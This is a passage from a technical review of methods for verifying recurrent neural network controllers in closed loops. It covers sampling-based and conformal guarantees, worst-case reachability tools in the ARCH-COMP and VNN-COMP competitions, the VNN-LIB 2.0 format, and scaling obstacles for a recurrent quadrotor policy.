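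Even if the classifier's error rate were measured on uniform draws, it would not limit the error in the result. RNN-ProVe divides the violations by the number of accepted states, which are a small part of the hidden space, so a small classifier error can have a large effect. On the 16×16 grid, the classifier accepted 12.7 percent of the draws and had an error rate of 1.64 percent. If all its errors were feasible states that it wrongly rejected, and all of these led to collisions, the true violation rate would be about 12 percent, above the stated limit of 3.4 percent. On the 4×4 grid, where the error rate was 0.03 percent, the same calculation gives at most 1.7 percent, which is within the stated error.

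The formal definition also uses a different denominator, the volume of the whole hidden space, which would make the rate for the 4×4 grid 0.18 percent instead of 1.42 percent.

A deeper problem is that the feasible hidden states in these tasks are isolated points without volume, as in the two-variable loop. A robot that starts in a fixed cell and has four moves can have at most about a million histories after ten steps, and each history produces one hidden state. A perfect classifier would therefore reject practically every uniform draw. Almost all the states that RNN-ProVe accepts are ones that no run has produced, in regions around the recorded points that the classifier labels feasible. On the 4×4 grid, the baseline gave 1.44 percent with an exact feasibility test and 1.43 percent with the classifier. The agreement is reassuring, but the paper doesn't explain how an exact test assigns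 a volume to isolated points.

A share of volume also differs from the probability of a violation in use. Suppose a policy is safe in half of the hidden-state volume and collides in the other half. The violation rate by volume is 50 percent, but the robot might collide in one run in 10,000 or in most runs, depending on how often it enters the unsafe half. Marzari and Marchesini interpret the percentage as the likelihood of bad behaviour when the robot reaches a position "from arbitrary feasible histories". The percentage is more useful as a measure of how sensitive a policy is to its memory than as a failure rate.

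The recordings come from training, so they may not match deployment. A policy's weights change as it trains, so the same history later produces a different hidden state. Unless the recorded histories are replayed through the final network, some of the data come from earlier versions of it. A sensor fault or an unfamiliar obstacle can also produce hidden states that never occurred in training, and the classifier may reject them.

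RNN-ProVe currently handles only discrete states, observations and actions. Marzari and Marchesini suggest dividing continuous spaces into cells or using conservative reachable sets, but they leave both to future work. They also acknowledge that the method is inefficient for rare violations. The number of samples required grows with 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, so an error of 0.01 percentage points at 99 percent confidence would need about 265 million accepted samples for the estimate alone. A test in which no run fails needs a number of samples that grows only with 1/ε.

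### Whole runs as samples

Sampling complete runs avoids the feasibility problem, because every hidden state in a simulated run is feasible in the simulator. Bonassi and colleagues did this for the LSTM with five units described earlier, using the scenario approach. They drew random initial states and input sequences of 2,000 steps, simulated the network for each and recorded the largest output. The largest value over all the simulations then serves as a bound for new runs. They used the condition

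N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

which gives 2,964 simulations for a violation probability of 1 percent and β = 10⁻⁶. This formula is stricter than necessary here. The largest of N independent values is exceeded with probability above ε only if all N fell below that level, so the earlier formula applies and 1,375 simulations would be enough.

*On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) adds that an analyst must first show that the set of reachable outputs is bounded, which the stability condition on the LSTM's weights ensures. The sampled bound can be much tighter than one computed from the stability proof. For this LSTM, it was close to the bound for the simulated chemical reactor that the network imitates.

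The guarantee covers only inputs like those in the sample. Bonassi and colleagues used inputs that stay constant for 300 to 2,000 seconds and then jump to a new random level. An input that oscillates every minute never occurs in this sample, but a feedback controller could produce one. For a controller with memory, the analyst should therefore simulate the plant and controller together, so the sample contains the inputs the loop produces.

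Conformal prediction is a related method that uses data to adjust a prediction. The analyst gives each calibration run a score, such as its largest distance from the predicted path, and uses one of the highest scores as the limit for new runs. In the standard version, a 95 percent guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, calculate that with 100 calibration runs, the limit covers less than 95 percent of new runs for 43.6 percent of possible calibration sets. Using the second-highest score instead of the fifth-highest reduces this to 3.7 percent. The higher limit made the reachable sets 27 percent larger in their test, but only 3 percent larger with 5,000 calibration runs.

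Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) compare these approaches in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*. All the approaches need independent runs from one fixed distribution, and their guarantees have the same form. For a reachable set already fixed, with 1,500 test runs and β = 10⁻⁹, simple counting bounded the violation probability at 2.3 percent and conformal prediction bounded it at 2.8 percent. Dietrich and colleagues recommend simple counting in most cases, and conformal prediction mainly for improving a poor initial set.

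### When the controller changes after calibration

Retraining a controller changes the distribution of runs, so the old calibration no longer applies. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of a change in distribution on a simulated linear plant with five state variables over five steps. They calibrated two kinds of reachable set directly on the plant states, using random commands, and both covered about 98 percent of similar runs. When the runs started at a corner of the starting set and used an extreme constant command, coverage fell to 66.7 percent for one kind and 11.3 percent for the other.

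Their alternative calibrates only the error of a linear model that predicts the plant's motion from the commands. It then adds this error to the set of states the model can reach with any permitted commands. This covers controllers with any kind of memory, because a command may depend on the entire history as long as it stays within its range. Coverage stayed above 99.7 percent in all tests, though the sets had about six times the volume. A formal guarantee for a new controller also needs a bound on the model's error, which the method doesn't provide.

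An analysis that allows every command within the limits is too pessimistic for an unstable plant. In the earlier example x′ = 1.2x + u with commands between −1 and 1, the set of possible states grows from zero to ±26 in ten steps, although the command u = −tanh(x) would keep x at zero. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in their test because the commands could vary by only 2.5 percent around a fixed value.

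*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) does include the controller's response. It calibrates a learned plant model and passes the model's error intervals through the policy at each step. The paper's policies depend only on the current state. A recurrent version would also have to include the hidden state, which needs no calibration because its update is known exactly. But the analyst would again have to bound the GRU or LSTM gates, a step that sampling whole runs avoids.

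### Worst case or probability

Marzari and Marchesini argue that exact worst-case verification of recurrent policies takes too much computation and is also "misaligned with the structure of history-dependent decision making". A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a policy that fails for 1 percent of feasible histories from one that fails for 13 percent, and crude bounds on the hidden state produce false alarms. The first objection is a good reason to measure violation rates, especially while a policy is still improving. The second is weaker, because false alarms come from loose sets rather than from worst-case verification itself. Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants that track plant and memory together, and have proved safety without a time limit for small recurrent controllers. The #P-hardness result doesn't show that worst-case verification is impractical either, since it concerns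 counting violations rather than excluding them.

Rare events are part of the case for worst-case proofs. Marzari and colleagues themselves write in their survey that testing alone cannot rule out failures, and that many serious failures come from unlikely events over long horizons. A bound of 1 percent per flight would allow ten crashes a day in a fleet that makes 1,000 flights a day. Showing with 99 percent confidence that fewer than one flight in ten million fails would take about 46 million simulated flights without a failure. At five minutes each, that is roughly 440 years of flight, or 16 days of computing at 10,000 times real time. The computation is feasible, but the simulator would have to produce rare gusts and sensor faults as often as they occur in real flights, and engineers seldom have the data to check this.

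Probabilities are even less useful against an opponent who can choose the conditions. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues show that the unsafe region can be large even when the violation probability is small. Suppose the possible starting states fill a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and 1 percent of that volume is unsafe. The unsafe states can then form a ball of radius 0.01^(1/d), which is 0.68 with twelve state variables. Random tests would rarely start inside this ball, but an opponent could choose to start at its centre. Limiting its radius to 0.1 would require a violation probability of at most 10⁻¹².

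Samples can support a worst-case guarantee if the analyst also knows how fast the outcome can change between them. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) enlarges a sampled set by a margin based on the loop's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the loop can magnify a difference. For a memoryless controller with two layers of five units, about 1,376 samples were enough for the enlarged set to contain every reachable state with probability at least 0.9999. The calculation sets the constant to 1 because the loop is stable, but stability alone doesn't justify this, since a stable loop can magnify differences before they die out.

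Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues prove that this approach can't scale to many dimensions. The number of samples grows as (L/γ)ᵈ, where L is the Lipschitz constant, γ is the permitted error and d is the number of dimensions. For d = 12 and L/γ = 10, this is 10¹². They conclude that when an engineer has already accepted sampling, removing the probabilities rarely justifies the extra samples. A hidden state that always starts at zero doesn't increase d, but independent sensor noise increases it at every step.

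A worst-case proof holds only for its model, and the hardware tests of Curcio and colleagues show how controllers with either a worst-case or a statistical guarantee can fail when the real system differs from the model. An early cart-pole policy passed the statistical test in simulation but failed to stabilize the real pole. The linear quadrotor controller had a mathematical proof for a model without disturbances, and it failed when a strong fan blew on the aircraft. A worst-case proof could have covered the fan if it had included every gust up to a stated strength. A statistical guarantee would also have needed to assume how often such gusts occur, which is harder to justify than a limit on their strength.

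## What current tools accept and how far they reach

Much of the work on verifying recurrent controllers is research code written for a single paper. An engineer with a trained policy would more likely start from a maintained tool, and two annual competitions give a good picture of what those tools can do. ARCH-COMP has a category for tools that verify a neural controller together with its plant, and VNN-COMP is for tools that verify networks on their own. Neither competition has a documented benchmark with a recurrent network.

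### Closed-loop tools

For the 2026 ARCH competition, Sasaki and colleagues define the controller as a feedforward network whose input is the current plant state. This definition does not include a hidden state, an observation window or an estimator. One benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a partial exception because it stores its previous decision. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) competed on the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025.

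The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers each. The largest interface, in an airplane model, has 12 inputs and six outputs. The tools proved, refuted and left open essentially the same cases as the year before. The main progress was in speed. After a rewrite of its libraries, JuliaReach took 14 minutes instead of 40 on a double pendulum.

The tools also treat time differently. In the benchmarks, the controller reads the plant state at fixed intervals and holds its command in between. immrax instead models the controller as reacting continuously, and it found a violation for a single pendulum that the other three tools proved safe. This simplification would not work for a recurrent controller, because its hidden state changes once per sample and its update rule doesn't directly describe what happens between samples.

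*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists a fifth tool, NNV from Vanderbilt University, which did not take part in 2026. NNV was the only entrant whose description mentioned recurrent networks. The description lists star-set analysis of recurrent networks and analysis of control loops as separate abilities, and Tran and colleagues' published tests of the recurrent part were all open-loop. A user would still have to combine the two analyses to verify a recurrent controller in a control loop.

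CROWN-Reach may be closer to handling a GRU than its entry suggests. It bounds the controller with auto_LiRPA, which supports recurrent networks, and encloses the plant's motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval. It combines the two symbolically, which preserves some of the relationship between state and command. Its developers could add a GRU by treating the hidden values as extra plant variables that change only at each sample.

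### Verifiers for single networks

VNN-COMP is much larger. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 benchmarks with fully connected, convolutional, residual and transformer networks, but no recurrent ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems. None of the 26 benchmarks with a description contains a recurrent network. The other four are new and have no descriptions yet, but the names of two suggest that they use the feedforward ACAS Xu networks.

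One benchmark does take a history as input. The aerospace company Collins supplied three convolutional networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last from sensor readings at several successive time steps. The networks have 400 to 800 inputs, and a typical requirement lets two to 16 of them vary by 5 to 40 percent. The estimate doesn't affect the next reading, so the problem is open-loop and involves only one window. It therefore doesn't test whether a tool can keep overlapping windows consistent.

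A recurrent benchmark is unlikely to enter the main track soon, because it would need votes from the teams behind at least half of the participating tools, and only three of the 13 tool descriptions from 2026 mention recurrent networks. It would need only a proposal and one team's vote to enter the second track, which also counts towards a published ranking.

The table shows what the developers state about their own tools. The information on Marabou, which entered neither competition in 2026, comes from the survey by Marzari and colleagues.

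| Tool | Recurrent networks | Closed loop | Competition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Yes, through auto_LiRPA | Through CROWN-Reach | VNN-COMP, first place |
| PyRAT | Yes | Not mentioned | VNN-COMP, third place |
| NNV | Yes, with star sets | Yes | VNN-COMP, fifth place |
| CORA | Not mentioned | Yes | Both |
| JuliaReach | Not mentioned | Yes | ARCH-COMP |
| immrax | Not mentioned | Yes, with continuous feedback | ARCH-COMP |
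| Marabou | Not listed | Not listed | Neither |

Of the formal tools they compare, Marzari and colleagues list only α,β-CROWN as supporting recurrent networks, but NNV and PyRAT also support them, according to their developers. Marzari and colleagues classify all three tools as step-wise, meaning that the tools analyse the policy without the plant. The only formal method they classify as multi-step is the Lyapunov approach of Yang and colleagues, which also covers controllers with a neural observer.

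We can't tell how well a tool handles recurrent networks from a statement that it supports them. The best evidence for α,β-CROWN is the GenBaB study, whose longest LSTM tests had seven steps. PyRAT's description includes no results for recurrent networks, and no competition has compared the three tools on a recurrent network.

### What the file formats can express

Competition tools read the network from an ONNX file and the requirement from a VNN-LIB file, and the main restriction has been in VNN-LIB. ONNX has operators for plain recurrent layers, LSTMs and GRUs. An analyst can also write one step of a GRU as matrix multiplications, sigmoids, tanhs and products, which more tools are likely to accept.

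Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB describes a single network with one input and one output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists this as one of the format's weaknesses, and several VNN-COMP benchmarks contain workarounds for the format's limits. One benchmark has a requirement that compares a controller's output with its input, so its proposers added a connection that copies the input to the output. Another, for power grids, involves sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so its proposers built the grid equations into the network file.

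*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives two objections to merging several copies of a network into one file. The solver can't share bounds between the copies, and the file it verifies is no longer the file that runs on the hardware. For an unrolled recurrent controller, both problems grow with the number of steps.

Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and state that one is identical to another. It also allows equations between their inputs and outputs, which is enough to describe a short closed loop. Take the earlier two-variable loop, and let the controller network have inputs x and h and outputs u and k, where k is the new memory. To check that |x| is below 0.3 after two steps, an analyst declares two identical copies, numbered 0 and 1, and writes:

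- −1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1 and h₀ = 0, for the starting set
- h₁ = k₀, which passes the memory on
- x₁ = x₀ + u₀, which moves the plant
- x₁ + u₁ ≥ 0.3 or x₁ + u₁ ≤ −0.3, for the violation

The solver looks for numbers that satisfy all four lines. In the true loop x₁ + u₁ is always zero, so no such numbers exist and the requirement holds. A solver that bounds each copy separately can still fail to prove this, because the format preserves the relationship between x₁ and h₁ but the solver need not use it.

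The grammar has no syntax for repeating a constraint at every step, so a query over 500 steps needs 500 declared copies. A script can easily generate such a file, but few solvers would be able to handle it. The grammar also has no sine function, so the plant equations for a pendulum or a quadrotor would still have to go into an ONNX file.

Checking an invariant takes only one copy of the controller, because the check covers a single step from any state in the set. The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP already has problems of this kind. Each of its network files combines a plant, a controller and a learned safety certificate, and the solver has to show that the loop can't leave the certified set in one step. The plants have two to six state variables, and the controllers have no memory. Adding the current hidden state to the inputs and the next hidden state to the outputs would turn this into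 a check for a recurrent controller, without changing the format.

Version 2.0 also requires the analyst to declare the number type each network uses. Version 1.0 left this open, so a solver could prove a requirement for exact real numbers while the hardware computed with 32-bit numbers. The difference matters more for a recurrent controller, because the memory can carry a rounding error into later steps. ONNX still has no formal definition of what its operators compute. A working group has been preparing one for a subset of ONNX since 2024, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.

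Tool developers adopted version 2.0 quickly. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track had a version 2.0 file, and four in the second track came only in that version. α,β-CROWN scored at least as many points as any other tool on each of these four. Some tools used the old files when the new ones contained constructs they couldn't read.

Closed-loop tools have no comparable standard. Sasaki and colleagues distribute plant models as MATLAB functions and requirements as plain text, and each team translates them by hand. They suggest a single file that would specify the plant, the feedback connection, the control period and the requirement. To cover memory, the file would also need to specify the update function, the memory's initial value, when the controller resets it, and how the controller fills an observation window at the start.

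### Five hundred steps without memory

The cart-pole benchmark in the ARCH competition shows how hard it is to verify a long horizon, even with a memoryless controller. The plant has only four state variables, but the controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds and the requirement covers ten seconds, so the proof has to extend over 500 steps of the loop.

Only CORA reported a proof, and only after the starting set was shrunk to 40 percent of its width in each dimension. In four dimensions that leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 percent, of the volume, and the computation took 227 seconds. Dividing each dimension into three would cover the full set with 81 boxes, each slightly narrower than the one CORA verified. At 227 seconds per box this would take about five hours, but the boxes near the corners start further from the target and might be harder to verify.

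Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the bounds become too loose because the control steps are so frequent. A simple calculation supports this. If each step makes the computed set one percent wider than necessary and these errors compound, the set is 5 percent too wide after five steps, 64 percent too wide after 50, and about 145 times as wide as necessary after 500. When the control loop shrinks differences between trajectories and the computed sets capture this, old errors fade instead, which is presumably why CORA could finish.

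Besides the horizon, the required precision makes verification difficult. The cart can start up to 10 centimetres from the centre of the track, and from the eighth second on it must stay within one millimetre of the centre. Much looser bounds could be enough to prove that the cart merely stays on the track.

### The same distance for a recurrent quadrotor policy

RAPTOR is a useful yardstick because it is one of the smallest recurrent policies that have flown on real hardware. It was trained at 100 decisions per second, so a five-second guarantee covers 500 steps. The joint state has 32 dimensions, as counted earlier. Each GRU step involves 48 products and a total of 48 sigmoids and tanhs, so five seconds involve 24,000 products and 24,000 sigmoids and tanhs.

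The table compares this with closed loops that researchers have analysed over a fixed number of steps.

| Loop | Joint dimensions | Steps | Gate products | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, CORA | 4 | 500 | 0 | Proved for 2.6% of the starting volume |
| Quadrotor, CORA and CROWN-Reach | 12 | 50 | 0 | Proved for the whole starting set |
| Two carts, Zhang and Xu | 12 | 4, to the fifth time step | 0 | Exact reachable sets |
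| Pendulum, Akintunde and colleagues | 18 | 8 | 0 | Definite answers, including a real fault |
| Quadrotor, RAPTOR | 32 | 500 | 24,000 | No proof |

The recurrent results in the table stop at eight steps, but Hosseini and colleagues verified ten steps of a simulated lunar lander with a controller that has 64 memory units. All of these networks use ReLUs, so none of the proofs involved gates. Prover and GenBaB analysed a seven-step LSTM digit network, which has 672 products, about a thirty-sixth of RAPTOR's total, and no plant.

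The quadrotor from the ARCH competition makes a fairer comparison than the cart-pole, because it has the same twelve motion variables. Its controller issues ten commands a second and has three layers of 64 sigmoid units, so each step involves 192 smooth functions, four times as many as in RAPTOR's GRU. The aircraft must climb to about one metre within five seconds, starting anywhere in a region that extends 40 centimetres from the origin in each direction. CORA proved that it does in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes, while JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each position and velocity.

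RAPTOR's network is therefore small enough for current tools. If CROWN-Reach could analyse it with the same number of boxes and the same time per step, 500 steps would take just under ten hours. It would actually take longer because the joint state has more dimensions, but many users would wait a few days for a safety proof. But it is unclear whether the bounds would still be useful after 500 steps.

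Short time steps affect the memory differently from the plant. If the bounds on a quadrotor's acceleration command are too loose by 0.1 metres per second squared, holding the command for a tenth of a second adds 0.01 metres per second to the uncertainty in velocity. Ten commands held for a hundredth of a second each add the same total, so running the controller at a higher rate doesn't by itself make this error worse.

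A GRU, however, performs a complete update at every step, whatever the step length. If the bounds on each update are too loose by 0.01, the excess can reach 0.1 after ten updates. The excess is smaller if the gates retain nearly all of the old memory at each step, because new content enters with little weight. The actual growth depends on the trained weights and the width of the starting set. Calculating this growth for RAPTOR's first 10 or 20 steps would take little compute and would show whether longer proofs are plausible.

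The starting set in the ARCH benchmark is also easier than it looks, because all angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. RAPTOR has to recover from being switched on in flight, so a proof for that situation would need starting ranges for all twelve motion variables, and preferably for the motor speeds too.

An invariant would avoid the 500 steps. One step of RAPTOR has only 48 gate products, far fewer than the digit networks have, but the check would have to cover a whole region of the 32-dimensional joint space. The largest comparable proof, for the planar quadrotor with lidar, covered only eight dimensions and needed 2.7 billion boxes. Someone would also have to find a suitable invariant before a verifier could check it.

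### Engineering obstacles

The missing file format and the assumption in closed-loop tools that the controller reads only the plant state are both engineering problems that require no new theory. The equations for the joint state are known, auto_LiRPA has the rules for bounding a GRU, and several tools have working plant analysis. The remaining work is to write the code that connects these parts.

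AI coding tools have made building verifiers much less work. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, MILP solving and branch-and-bound. In the 2026 competition, it finished second of 13 tools in the main track and second of six in the other track. Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it in the main track. Extending an existing closed-loop tool to recurrent networks looks like a smaller job than building Vibecheck.

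New verifiers also need tests with known answers. In the main track of the same competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. VNN-COMP includes two benchmarks designed to expose such errors, but neither contains a recurrent network. One encodes logical formulas whose answers the proposer knows, and the other hides counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find.

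Such a test could have caught the suspected errors in RnnVerify. It could start with simple loops that have exact solutions, like the two-variable example. A tool that reports an upper bound below the true maximum for such a loop must contain a mistake.

### Mathematical obstacles

Even with better software, bounds would still grow over hundreds of steps. A tool has to track how the plant and memory are related, enclose every gate product, and simplify its sets often enough to finish, but each simplification loses some of the relationship. No published method has been shown to do this for a gated controller in a closed loop, even over 50 steps. Finding invariants in 32 dimensions is also an open problem.

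Changing how a controller is trained may help more than improving the verifier. The ARCH competition includes a robot that must drive around an obstacle, with two controllers of the same size. One comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other from a method that trains on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds, while JuliaReach could verify only the second. Nobody has reported the same experiment with a recurrent controller, but the auto_LiRPA tests on film reviews suggest that training can also make an LSTM much easier to verify.

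### Plant models

Even with both kinds of progress, the plant model might not match the hardware. The competition models are often far simpler than the machines they represent. The airplane benchmark sets the mass, the three main moments of inertia and gravity all to 1. The quadrotor benchmark fixes the yaw torque at zero and has no motor delay, although RAPTOR needs its memory partly to handle the response of real motors.

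Adding motor delays and sensor filters to the model is routine, and each one adds a few dimensions to the joint state. Bounding the remaining error between model and aircraft is harder, because it requires measurements across every flight condition the proof covers. Engineers can collect such data for one aircraft in a laboratory, but RAPTOR's main advantage is that it flies aircraft nobody has measured. A proof for all of them would have to treat weight, thrust and motor response as unknown constants. Each constant adds a dimension to the starting set, and its range has to include every quadrotor that might run the policy.
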